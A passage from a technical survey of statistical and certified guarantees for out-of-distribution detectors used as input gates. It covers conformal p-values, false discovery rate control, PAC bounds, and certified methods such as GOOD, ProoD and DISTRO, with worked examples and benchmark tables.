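Engineers train a detector on part of the inside data and keep n other inside inputs, the calibration set, out of training. They compute a score for each calibration input. In this section a higher score means a more unusual input, so the gate accepts low scores. For a new input with score s, the conformal p-value is

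p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1).

The gate rejects the input if p is at most α, the chosen limit on false alarms.

The limit holds because, when the new input is inside the domain, its score and the calibration scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. (Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker condition.) If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. If it ranks k-th from the top, k − 1 calibration scores lie above it, so p = k/(n + 1). The gate therefore rejects only when k is at most α(n + 1), which happens with probability at most α. Ties can only raise p, which makes false alarms rarer.

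With n = 999 calibration inputs and α = 0.01, there are 1,000 equally likely ranks and the gate rejects the top ten, so the false-alarm probability is exactly 1%. With only 50 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, so a 1% test still satisfies the guarantee but never rejects anything.

### Why outside inputs get through

The proof considers only inside inputs. Outside inputs can have any scores at all, and the false-alarm limit stays the same.

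Suppose inside scores follow a standard normal curve and outside scores follow the same curve shifted upwards. With a large calibration set, a 1% test accepts every score below about 2.33, and a 5% test accepts every score below about 1.64.

| Shift of outside scores | AUC | Outside inputs accepted by a 1% test | Outside inputs accepted by a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 91% | 74% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 63% | 36% |
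| 3 | 0.98 | 25% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 5% | 1% |

The guarantee on false alarms holds in all four rows. It would also hold for a detector that ignored the input and returned a random number, and a 1% test using that detector would accept 99% of outside inputs.

An input accepted by a 1% test can be much less than 99% likely to be inside. For example, if half of all inputs come from outside and their scores are shifted by 1, about 48% of accepted inputs are outside.

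Real detectors often resemble the upper rows of the table. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) reports an FPR95 of 60% to 96% on OpenOOD, a standard collection of benchmarks. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) reports 32% to 91% with CIFAR-10 as the inside data.

### The average guarantee and the calibration set in hand

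The 1% false-alarm rate in the example is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs, but an operator has only one calibration set and may use it for years. If that set happens to contain unusually few high scores, the threshold is too low, and the false-alarm rate stays above 1% for as long as the set is in use.

With 999 calibration inputs, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. The resulting false-alarm rate averages 1% across calibration sets but exceeds 1% for about 46% of them. For 95% of sets, it lies between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 99,999 inputs, that range narrows to 0.94% to 1.06%.

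Bates and colleagues therefore construct p-values with a stronger property, calibration-conditional validity. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the false-alarm rate is at most t at every threshold t simultaneously. They illustrate the difference with many researchers who each collect their own data. The ordinary guarantee holds on average across the researchers, while the stronger one holds for at least a fraction 1 − δ of them.

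The stronger guarantee makes the gate miss more outside inputs. Suppose the gate uses a single threshold chosen in advance. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 1% for at least 90% of calibration sets of size 999, it can reject only scores above the sixth-highest calibration score, instead of the tenth. This lowers the average false-alarm rate to 0.6%, but with outside scores shifted by 3, it raises the false-acceptance rate from 25% to about 31%.

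### Testing many inputs together

Sharing a calibration set also causes problems when an operator tests a whole batch, for instance to check whether any image from a flight lies outside the domain. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, sums their logarithms and assumes they are independent. Conformal p-values are not independent, because unusually low calibration scores make every new input look strange. The correlation between any two of them is only 1/(n + 2), but its effect accumulates over a large batch.

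Bates and colleagues calculate that if the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, a nominal 5% test raises an alarm on 20.5% of batches that contain no outside input. This rate approaches 50% as the batch grows relative to the calibration set. Their formula gives 5.8% for a batch a tenth the size of the calibration set, so the problem is small when the calibration set is much larger than the batch. Correcting the threshold for Fisher's method removes the problem.

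The operator often wants to know which inputs in the batch are outside the certified domain. Someone may have to examine each rejected input, so a natural measure of error is the false discovery proportion, the share of rejected inputs that are really inside. Its expected value is the false discovery rate (FDR).

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and rejects the inputs with the k smallest p-values. Suppose a batch of ten has p-values of 0.002, 0.015, 0.024 and 0.06, followed by six above 0.1. With α = 10%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and so on. The third p-value is below its limit and no later one is, so the procedure rejects three inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that the dependence between conformal p-values does not invalidate this procedure, so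 the FDR stays below α on average.

FDR control also concerns false alarms, so a procedure that rejects nothing has an FDR of zero, and controlling FDR can make a gate more permissive. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are outside the domain, with scores shifted by 3. A 1% test rejects about 99 inside images and 75 outside ones, so 57% of its alarms are false. With a large enough calibration set, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% rejects only about 40 images, roughly four of them inside. The operator wastes much less time on false alarms, but the gate accepts 64 of the 100 outside images instead of 25.

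#### Bounds on the realized proportion

An FDR of 10% is an average over repeated experiments, so the proportion of false discoveries in one batch can be much higher. The guarantee also fails if the operator changes α after seeing the results. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) addresses both problems with an upper bound on the proportion of false discoveries that holds at every threshold simultaneously with a chosen probability.

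The fraction of rejections that are false can be bounded by simulation. The joint distribution of the inside inputs' p-values depends only on the number of calibration inputs and the number of inside inputs in the batch, not on the data or the detector. A computer can therefore simulate it with random numbers and find a curve that the count of inside p-values below each threshold rarely exceeds. Dividing the curve's value at a threshold by the number of inputs rejected there gives the bound. If the value is six and the gate rejects 40 inputs, the bound is 15%.

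In a synthetic test with 1,000 calibration inputs and 1,000 new ones, a tenth of them outside, the bound held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs, against a target of 90. The task in a second experiment was to select, from 30,060 pairs of drugs and disease targets, those that bind strongly. The bound held in 92 of 100 runs. Song and colleagues note that the bound can be loose at any single threshold and that it requires exchangeable data.

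To tighten the bound, they also compute an upper limit on how many inputs in the batch are inside the domain, which gives a lower limit on how many are outside. If that lower limit is 50 and the gate rejected 40 inputs, the gate accepted at least 10 outside inputs. The calculation can therefore reveal false acceptances, but it cannot show that there were none.

#### P-values that take account of context

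Some inputs are unusual only in context. Bicycle rentals peak at around 8:00 and 18:00, so a count that is normal at 8:00 may be very unusual at 3:00. An ordinary conformal test compares the 3:00 count with counts from all hours, so it may accept the input.

A localized p-value gives more weight to calibration inputs from a similar context. Weighting the count in the formula for p breaks the guarantee, because the weights depend on the new input and treat it differently from the others. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restores the guarantee with a second ranking, which compares how unusual each input is for its context, using the same formula for the calibration inputs and the new one. Reordering these inputs does not change the formula, so the results are exchangeable and the original proof applies. The method also uses the other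 unlabelled test inputs to improve the estimate of what is normal in each context, with a correction because some of them may lie outside the domain.

The table compares the proposed method with an earlier localized method and with ordinary conformal p-values, using a model's prediction error as the score. The target was a false discovery rate (FDR) of at most 20%.

| Method | House prices: FDR | House prices: outside inputs accepted | Bicycle rentals: FDR | Bicycle rentals: outside inputs accepted |
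|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 15.2% | 20.8% | 15.8% | 42.7% |
| Earlier localized method | 16.8% | 38.5% | 23.8% | 60.7% |
| Ordinary conformal | 15.0% | 43.5% | 14.5% | 74.2% |

Context helps, but even the best method accepted more than 40% of the altered rental counts. The house-price results probably overstate detection performance, because the "outside" houses were those with the largest scores under a model trained on the full dataset. This favors detectors that use the same kind of score.

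### What a bound on false acceptance needs

Engineers can use the conformal argument to limit false acceptances by swapping the roles of the two kinds of input. Suppose they have 999 outside inputs that are exchangeable with the outside inputs the gate will receive. The gate accepts a new input only if at most nine of the 999 score as low as it or lower. By the same proof, the gate accepts an outside input with probability at most 1%.

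Now the false-alarm rate has no guaranteed limit. In the normal-curve example, this gate rejects 25% of inside inputs if the shift is 3 and 91% if the shift is 1. The assumption is also much harder to justify. Engineers can collect inside inputs by operating the system as intended, but a calibration set of foggy images gives no bound for smoke or a cracked lens.

#### Learning from a contaminated sample

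Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, showed that the outside examples need no labels. They were motivated by surveys of freshwater insects, where the samples include species the classifier was not trained on. The scientists have one set of specimens from known species only, and an unsorted set in which a share c belongs to unknown species. They may have a reasonable estimate of c from experience.

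For any threshold, let F₀ be the share of clean inputs that score below it, Fₘ the share of unsorted inputs and Fₐ the share of outside inputs. The unsorted set is a mixture, so Fₘ = (1 − c)F₀ + cFₐ, and therefore

Fₐ = (Fₘ − (1 − c)F₀) / c.

Fₐ is the false-acceptance rate at a given threshold. If c is 10%, and 90% of clean inputs and 82% of unsorted inputs score below the threshold, then Fₐ = (0.82 − 0.9 × 0.9)/0.1 = 10%. The algorithm picks the highest threshold at which the estimate of Fₐ is at most a target q.

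Dividing by c magnifies sampling errors. If the true value of Fₘ were 83% rather than 82%, the false-acceptance rate would be 20%. The theorem accounts for this. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false-acceptance rate is at most q + ε if each of the two sets contains more than

½ × ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − c)/c)²

inputs. For q and ε of 5% each and δ = 5%, that is about 7,900 inputs per set when half of the unsorted inputs are outside, 315,000 when a tenth are, and 35 million when one in a hundred is. Outside inputs should be rare in a well-run system, so the guarantee is most expensive where a gate would normally operate.

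The theorem is pessimistic, but the algorithm did exceed its target false-acceptance rate in simulations with small samples. With a target of 2% and c = 1%, it accepted 29% of outside inputs when each set had 100 inputs, and 7% when each had 10,000. With c = 10% and 10,000 inputs in each set, it accepted 2.5%.

The bound holds for a detector of any quality, but a poor detector raises more false alarms. The journal version, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), reports tests on six standard datasets with a target of detecting 95% of outside inputs. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0.06% to 85%, depending on the dataset and on c.

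#### The share of outside inputs is the weak point

The guarantee still holds if engineers overestimate c, provided outside inputs tend to score higher than inside ones. But an overestimate lowers the threshold, which causes more false alarms. In the 2022 experiments, overestimating c by up to one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by as much as 25 percentage points.

Underestimating c is dangerous. In the example above, assuming that c is 9% instead of 10% lowers the estimated false-acceptance rate from 10% to about 1%, although the gate accepts the same inputs.

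Data alone cannot rule this out. Liu and colleagues explain that any share larger than the true one fits the two sets equally well, because some inputs in the mixture could be outside inputs that look exactly like inside ones. Many estimators therefore look for the smallest share that fits, which can be lower than the true share. The journal version tests nine estimators and finds that several give reasonable values, but the true share could still be higher than the estimate. A safety guarantee needs an upper bound, which has to come from knowledge of the application.

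#### Learning from human labels during operation

Vishwakarma and colleagues collect examples of outside inputs while the system runs. At first an expert examines every input. Later the expert examines every input the gate rejects and a random sample of those it accepts. If the sample is one in five, each outside input found in it counts five times in the estimated false-acceptance rate, to account for the accepted inputs nobody examined. The gate relaxes its threshold only to levels where an upper confidence limit on this rate is below 5%. The limit is anytime-valid and holds at all thresholds simultaneously.

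The waiting time depends on how often inputs from outside the domain arrive. In simulations, the gate could start accepting inputs on its own after about 1,800 inputs when 20% were outside, and after 14,200 when 2.5% were, which is roughly 350 outside inputs in both cases. If one input in a thousand were outside, an expert would have to label about 350,000 inputs first. The simulations used a confidence limit with smaller constants than the proved one, so the proved version would take longer.

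Yamada and colleagues extend the method by retraining the score on the outside inputs found so far. This lets the gate accept more inside inputs at the same false-acceptance limit. Their proof covers a version that estimates the false-acceptance rate only from inputs that arrive after the latest retraining. Including inputs used to train the score would make it look better than it is.

Both guarantees assume that the outside distribution stays fixed. Vishwakarma and colleagues tested what happens when it changes halfway through a run of 100,000 inputs. The inside images were CIFAR-10 photographs, and the outside images changed from digits and textures to other photographs, which are harder to distinguish from CIFAR-10. The false-acceptance rate rose above 5% until enough new labels had arrived. Using only the most recent labels shortened this period, but the gate then had to stay stricter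 because it had fewer labels.

### Drift and correlation in time

The false-alarm guarantee fails if inside inputs change after calibration. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that detectors calibrated on training-time inside data had 1.94 times the intended false-alarm rate on later inside data. The spread of certain features had changed in the later data, and correcting for a change in the average did not help. Engineers who know how the distribution has changed can give more weight to calibration inputs that resemble the new ones, but a gate usually has to work without this knowledge.

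Some detectors adapt by adding inputs seen in operation to their reference data. This creates a feedback loop, because a wrongly added input makes similar mistakes more likely. The same paper proves that, for some ways of measuring similarity, the detector's behaviour changes abruptly once contamination passes a critical level, and does not recover as soon as contamination falls back below that level. The proposed remedy bases each decision to add an input only on evidence that earlier additions cannot affect. It limits the expected share of wrong additions in each batch, even if an adversary chooses the contaminating inputs. This protects the reference data but does not limit how many out-of-domain inputs the gate accepts.

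Correlation in time also breaks exchangeability, since 999 successive camera images may cover only 100 seconds of one flight in one kind of weather. Wu and colleagues attribute the earlier localized method's FDR of 23.8% on the bicycle data, above the 20% limit, to temporal dependence.

One remedy is to treat each flight as a single observation. Engineers can take the highest score from each of 999 flights and set the threshold at the tenth highest of these scores. If the next flight is exchangeable with the earlier ones, the chance of any false alarm during it is at most 1%. This method requires data from many flights, and the higher threshold lets through more images from outside the domain. The anytime-valid tests used with barrier certificates handle dependence over time differently, but they also limit only false alarms.

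### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An adversary can break the guarantee by changing scores after calibration. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) describes this for conformal prediction sets that classify network traffic. Engineers choose the threshold on clean traffic so that the set contains the true class with probability about 1 − α. An attack that makes the true class look implausible can reduce this probability to almost zero, and the threshold does not change because it depends only on the clean data.

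Testing in batches gives an attacker another way to interfere, because the decision on each input depends on the others. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (2025) finds that the procedure can lack robustness to such manipulation. In the earlier batch of ten, suppose an attacker alters the second input so that its p-value rises from 0.015 to 0.5. The procedure then rejects only the first input. It now accepts the unaltered input with a p-value of 0.024, which it rejected before.

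A conformal gate can keep its false-alarm guarantee under attack if engineers prove a limit on how far the attacker can move a score. Suppose the limit is 0.5. Raising the threshold of the 1% test from 2.33 to 2.83 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1% under attack. But if outside scores are shifted up by 3, the gate with the higher threshold accepts 43% of unaltered outside inputs, and 63% if the attacker lowers their scores by the full 0.5.

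To limit false acceptances instead, engineers have to calibrate on outside inputs and lower the threshold by 0.5. In the same example, this keeps the false-acceptance rate at 1% under attack but rejects 43% of inside inputs. The 1% is still an average over outside inputs drawn at random. An attacker who can test 300 of them in advance has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that the gate accepts, and can then reuse it. For this reason, Liu and colleagues write that their kind of guarantee makes no sense in adversarial settings, which need a different kind.

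## Detectors with proved bounds around outside inputs

An attacker who has an image from outside the domain can search for a small change that makes the gate accept it. Engineers can't test every possible change, but they can compute an upper limit on the detector's score that holds for all changes up to a stated size. Unlike in the conformal examples, a higher score here means the input looks more like the inside data, so if the limit is below the gate's threshold, no such change gets the image accepted. Since 2020, researchers have trained detectors to keep this limit low around known outside images.

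### Interval bound propagation in a small detector

The usual way to compute the limit is interval bound propagation, which tracks a range for each number, as in the earlier toy network. Suppose a detector takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes

g = 2 × max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 1.

It then turns g into a probability that the input is inside, 1/(1 + e^(−g)). For the outside example (0.2, 0.6), g is −1 and the probability is 0.27. The table gives the limits at each step of the detector when an attacker may change each number by up to 0.1 or 0.3.

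| Quantity | Changes up to 0.1 | Changes up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.6 to −0.2 | −1.0 to 0.2 |
| max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| g | −1 | −1 to −0.6 |
| Inside-probability | 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.35 |

The upper limit of x₁ − x₂ is the upper limit of x₁ minus the lower limit of x₂, because x₂ has a negative weight. Every layer of a larger network follows the same rule. Positive weights multiply the previous layer's upper limits, negative weights multiply its lower limits, and the sum is the new upper limit.

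### What a ball certificate covers

A ball is the set of all inputs within a given distance of an example. If we measure distance as the largest change to any single number, the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.2, 0.6) is a small square. The certificate proves that every input in this square gets an inside-probability of at most 0.27.

Whether the gate rejects these inputs depends on its threshold. A gate that accepts probabilities of 0.3 and above provably rejects the whole square. The limit for the larger square, of radius 0.3, is 0.35, which doesn't prove that this gate rejects every input in it. A gate with a threshold of 0.25 accepts even the unattacked example, though the certificate is still true.

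The certificate also does not cover any other outside input. For example, if (0.9, 0.1) is also outside, the detector gives it a probability of 0.65, and both gates accept it.

For colour photographs, the usual radius is about 0.01 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Two images of an approach at 4.5 degrees taken a second apart differ by far more than that wherever an edge has moved, so a certificate around the first does not cover the second. A sound gate would need a low enough limit on every outside input, but small balls around a finite set of examples leave out most of those inputs.

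### GOOD: training the limit down

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced a training method called GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection). The detector is an ordinary classifier whose score is its confidence, the probability it gives to the most likely class.

A classifier computes one number per class, the logit, and its confidence depends on the differences between logits. If no logit can exceed another by more than d within the ball, the confidence of a ten-class classifier there is at most 1/(1 + 9e^(−d)). This bound is 10%, the lowest confidence possible, when d is 0, and rises to 23% when d is 1 and 69% when d is 3.

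Training minimises

classification error on inside images + κ × average of log(d²/2 + 1) over outside images,

where κ sets the weight of the second term. The logarithm keeps training stable, because d can be enormous at first. Even a d of 100 adds a penalty of only 8.5. Once d is small, the penalty is close to d²/2.

The outside images came from a collection of 80 million small photographs, some of which show the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10. Training for low confidence on those photographs also lowers confidence on inside images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore developed a quantile variant. It ranks the outside images in each training batch by their worst-case penalty, applies that penalty to a chosen percentage with the lowest values, and penalises the rest only for their confidence without an attack. GOOD₈₀ uses 80%, while GOOD₁₀₀ applies the worst-case penalty to every outside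 image. When GOOD₈₀ is trained on CIFAR-10, its confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee provably stays below 22.7% if no pixel value changes by more than 0.01.

### Clean, attacked and guaranteed AUC

The clean AUC uses unaltered images. For the worst-case AUC, an attacker replaces each outside image with the most inside-like version in its ball. Nobody can compute the worst-case AUC exactly for a large network, but the attacked AUC is an upper bound on it and the guaranteed AUC is a lower bound. The attacked AUC can be too high because an attack may miss the highest-scoring version of an image. The guaranteed AUC can be too low because interval bound propagation may overstate the highest score.

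The table compares GOOD with Outlier Exposure, a standard method that trains on the same outside images without computing bounds. The house-number images are photographs taken from the street.

| Inside images | Outside images | Radius | Method | Clean AUC | Attacked AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | Outlier Exposure | 1.000 | 0.602 | 0 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | GOOD₁₀₀ | 0.990 | 0.977 | 0.973 |
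| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | Outlier Exposure | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | GOOD₈₀ | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | GOOD₁₀₀ | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | Outlier Exposure | 0.927 | 0.509 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | GOOD₁₀₀ | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |

In the house-number result, the detector almost always ranks an inside image above an attacked outside one, but this only weakly limits false acceptance. The FPR95 is at most 20 × (1 − AUC), so an AUC of 0.973 guarantees only that the gate accepts no more than 54% of the attacked images.

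On CIFAR-10, GOOD₈₀'s guaranteed AUC is below the 0.5 of a detector that ignores the image and returns a random number, which no change to the image could lower. GOOD₁₀₀'s guaranteed AUC is slightly above 0.5, but its clean AUC falls to 0.700, below the 0.843 of an ordinary classifier with no training on outside images.

The result for letters is hard to interpret because the worst-case AUC could be between 0.033 and 0.538. The radius of 0.3 allows large changes, and some letters, such as i and l, already look like digits. Without an attack, GOOD₁₀₀ separates letters from digits very well, although it never saw a letter in training. Its average confidence is 98% on digits and 27% on letters, whereas Outlier Exposure averages 88% on letters.

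The guarantees come with little loss of accuracy. GOOD₈₀ classifies 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the same as an ordinarily trained network of the same design. Networks trained with interval bounds to resist attacks of a slightly smaller radius on the inside images reached only 71.2%.

### ProoD: a separate certified discriminator

GOOD works only with fairly shallow networks, because interval bounds become loose in deep ones. It also has to limit the difference between every pair of classes, and on CIFAR-100, with a hundred classes, retrained versions did not reach 25% accuracy. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid both problems by splitting the task between two networks. Their detector, ProoD, has a classifier of any design and a small discriminator that estimates the probability q(x)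 that the input x is inside. If the classifier gives class y the probability c(y), ProoD's output is

p(y) = c(y) × q(x) + (1 − q(x)) / K,

where K is the number of classes. An input that is surely outside gets the same probability for every class.

Because c(y) is never above 1, the confidence anywhere in a ball is at most

1/K + (1 − 1/K) × (highest q in the ball).

With ten classes and the small detector above as the discriminator, the limit is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.27 = 0.34 at radius 0.1 and 0.42 at radius 0.3. This holds even if the attacker makes the classifier completely certain. Only the discriminator needs interval bounds, and it has a single output. In training, each inside image adds log(1 + e^(−g)) to the discriminator's loss, and each outside image adds log(1 + e^ḡ), where ḡ is the upper limit on g in the ball.

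The discriminator learns from equal numbers of inside and outside images, so it underestimates the probability that an image is inside when a system receives mostly inside images. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant Δ to g before training the classifier. On CIFAR-10 they chose Δ = 3, which multiplies the odds of being inside by about 20. The same correction would raise the small detector's probability at (0.2, 0.6) from 0.27 to 0.88, and the limit on confidence at radius 0.1 from 0.34 to 0.89. The certificate would remain valid but limit confidence much less.

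The table shows the results at radius 0.01. The animals are photographs of nine kinds of animal from ImageNet.

| Inside / outside | Method | Clean AUC | Attacked AUC | Guaranteed AUC | Clean FPR95 | Attacked FPR95 | Guaranteed FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 0.911 | 0.009 | 0 | 52.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 0.898 | 0.468 | 0.461 | 48.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
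| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Discriminator alone | 0.629 | 0.578 | 0.571 | 83.9% | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 0.766 | 0.174 | 0.173 | 82.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Animals / flowers | ProoD | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 18.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Animals / flowers | Discriminator alone | 0.815 | 0.773 | 0.768 | 59.2% | 65.0% | 65.2% |

ProoD classifies 95.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, about as many as an ordinary network does, and its clean AUC is close to that of Outlier Exposure. The attacked and guaranteed AUCs differ by at most 0.014 on every outside set in the main comparison, so a better verifier could improve the guarantee only slightly.

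The FPR95 columns are the relevant ones for a gate, and the guarantee gives no useful limit there. The attack got almost every outside image accepted, so loose bounds are not the cause. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that useful limits on this rate are "beyond all current methods". The discriminator alone has a guaranteed limit, which is 63.7% in the best case, photographs of cars, but it accepts 51.7% of those even without an attack. The constant Δ is a likely reason the combined detector has no comparable limit. It pushes most inside-probabilities towards 1, so the combined score depends mainly on the classifier, which an attacker can manipulate.

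Meinke and colleagues also attacked ATOM and ACET, two methods that train on attacked outside images but provide no proved bounds. Earlier tests had reported nearly perfect attacked AUCs at a radius of 8/255, about 0.03. At the smaller radius of 0.01, the new attacks reduced ATOM's AUC to 0.144 with CIFAR-10 as the inside data and CIFAR-100 as the outside data. With the two datasets swapped, both methods fell to 0.002. Training for low confidence can make a network's output constant around outside images, so an attack that follows the slope of the score can fail even when the detector is weak. Meinke and colleagues therefore used many starting points and an attack that needs no slope. A guaranteed AUC doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

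#### Inputs far from the data

Another weakness of ordinary ReLU classifiers is that their confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. ProoD prevents this by making every weight in the discriminator's last layer negative. The values entering that layer cannot be negative, and far from the data they usually grow in proportion to the distance. The discriminator's output g therefore decreases without limit, and the confidence approaches 1/K.

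The small detector has a positive last weight, so at (100, 0) it gives a probability of almost 1 that the input is inside. If the last weight were negative, as in g = 1 − 2 × max(0, x₁ − x₂), g would be −199 at that point and the probability would be close to 0. But along the line from (0, 0) through (0.2, 0.6), x₁ − x₂ is negative, so g would stay at 1 and the probability at 0.73, however far out the input was. The theorem excludes such directions. Meinke and colleagues searched for them in a trained discriminator, and in all 100 directions they found, the inside-probability eventually fell to zero.

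This protection matters little for cameras, because pixel values have a fixed range and no image can be arbitrarily far from the others.

### DISTRO: certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate without analysing the network's layers. It adds random noise to the input many times and averages the network's outputs. Two nearby inputs produce largely the same noisy copies, so the average can't change quickly. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this a "black-box" property because the argument works for any classifier.

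Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, use it to bound confidence. Let p be the averaged confidence, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If p is above ½, then for any change shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), the averaged confidence is at most

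p + √(2/π) × Φ⁻¹(p).

Length here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With σ = 0.12, the value used in the experiments, a p of 0.6 gives a radius of 0.03 and a limit of 0.80. The limit reaches 1 at a p of about 0.66, so it is uninformative for more confident predictions. The largest radius with a useful limit is therefore about 0.05. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 0.01, as GOOD and ProoD allow, makes a change of length 0.55, eleven times that radius.

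The theorem also gives no certificate when p is ½ or less, the range a good detector should assign to outside images. Franco and colleagues give these images a score of 0, the most outside-like score possible, so their "guaranteed" AUC for this kind of certificate is not a true lower limit. ATOM gets 0.97 by this measure, but attacks of up to 0.01 per pixel value reduce its AUC to 0.45.

A tighter bound avoids both problems. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026), which certifies anomaly detectors for data recorded over time, uses a result that applies to any averaged score with a limited range. If a confidence p lies between 0 and 1, a change of length r in the input can raise it to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This limit requires no minimum p and never exceeds 1. When r is a quarter of σ, the limit is 0.39 for p = 0.3. For the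 earlier case of p = 0.6, it is 0.69 instead of 0.80.

Any smoothing certificate is probabilistic, because nobody can average over all possible noise. *Position* (2025) describes how the certifier estimates the average from samples and uses a confidence limit in place of the true value. Franco and colleagues use 10,000 noisy copies per image and accept a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. With that many copies, a camera taking ten images a second would require running the network 100,000 times a second. The certificate also applies only to the averaged classifier, so a gate that uses the original classifier has no guarantee.

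Their complete detector, DISTRO, puts a denoising diffusion model in front of the classifier and keeps ProoD's discriminator. With CIFAR-10 as the inside data, the AUC under attack, averaged over several outside sets, rose from 0.64 for ProoD to 0.83, and the FPR95 under attack fell from 86% to 35%. But the guaranteed AUC against changes of 0.01 per pixel value stayed at 0.60, and the guaranteed FPR95 stayed at 100%. They showed an improvement only against the attacks they tried, and they note that the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks much less effective. In a second comparison, where every method used the same network design and outside training images, the AUCs under attack were closer, at 0.65 for ProoD and 0.72 for DISTRO.

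### Certificates since 2023

The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) still named GOOD and ProoD as the certified methods for outside inputs. Some later detectors use similar tools without proving a bound. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) takes the median score of 25 noisy copies and rewards stability. With CIFAR-10 as the inside data, its best version accepted 82% of outside images attacked at a radius of 8/255.

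Other recent guarantees concern a different error or a different kind of input. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives a lower limit on the scores of inside images under attack, which helps against false alarms, but no matching upper limit for outside images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) does limit missed detections. Its detector provably refuses every adversarial example within a fixed Euclidean distance, though it also raises false alarms on unaltered images. The guarantee covers small changes that fool the classifier, so it doesn't extend to unaltered images of a new kind of object.

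*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows that a detector can stay within its certified limit on false alarms and still miss nearly all outside inputs. In one experiment, an attacker moved outside inputs towards their nearest inside neighbours in feature space. The certified limits on false alarms and on wrong additions to the reference data held at every attack strength, but the share of outside inputs that the detector caught fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

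Some certificates cover whole regions instead of balls. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) describes a network that learns boxes around normal data and tries to reconstruct each input. If an input lies outside every box, its reconstruction provably stays close to one fixed output, so the network can't reproduce arbitrary unfamiliar inputs. Every test point outside the boxes satisfied this bound, but the constraint needed for the certificate lowered the average AUC from 0.908 to 0.851.

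A verifier can also work backwards from the gate's decision. In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) compute a region that contains every input leading to a chosen output. If that output is "accept", the gate provably rejects everything outside the region. For the small detector with a threshold of 0.5, the accepted inputs are exactly those with x₁ ≥ x₂ + 0.5.

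*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) approximates such regions from both outside and inside, so the method can also prove that the gate accepts everything in a given region. The algorithm bounds the network with linear inequalities, then splits the input space into cases where a neuron is on or off and tightens the bounds in each. This takes seconds on a toy detector with two inputs, but computing an exact answer is infeasible for inputs with many dimensions. Engineers would still have to show that the accepted region lies inside the certified domain, which requires a written description of that domain.

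### Certifying outputs instead of inputs

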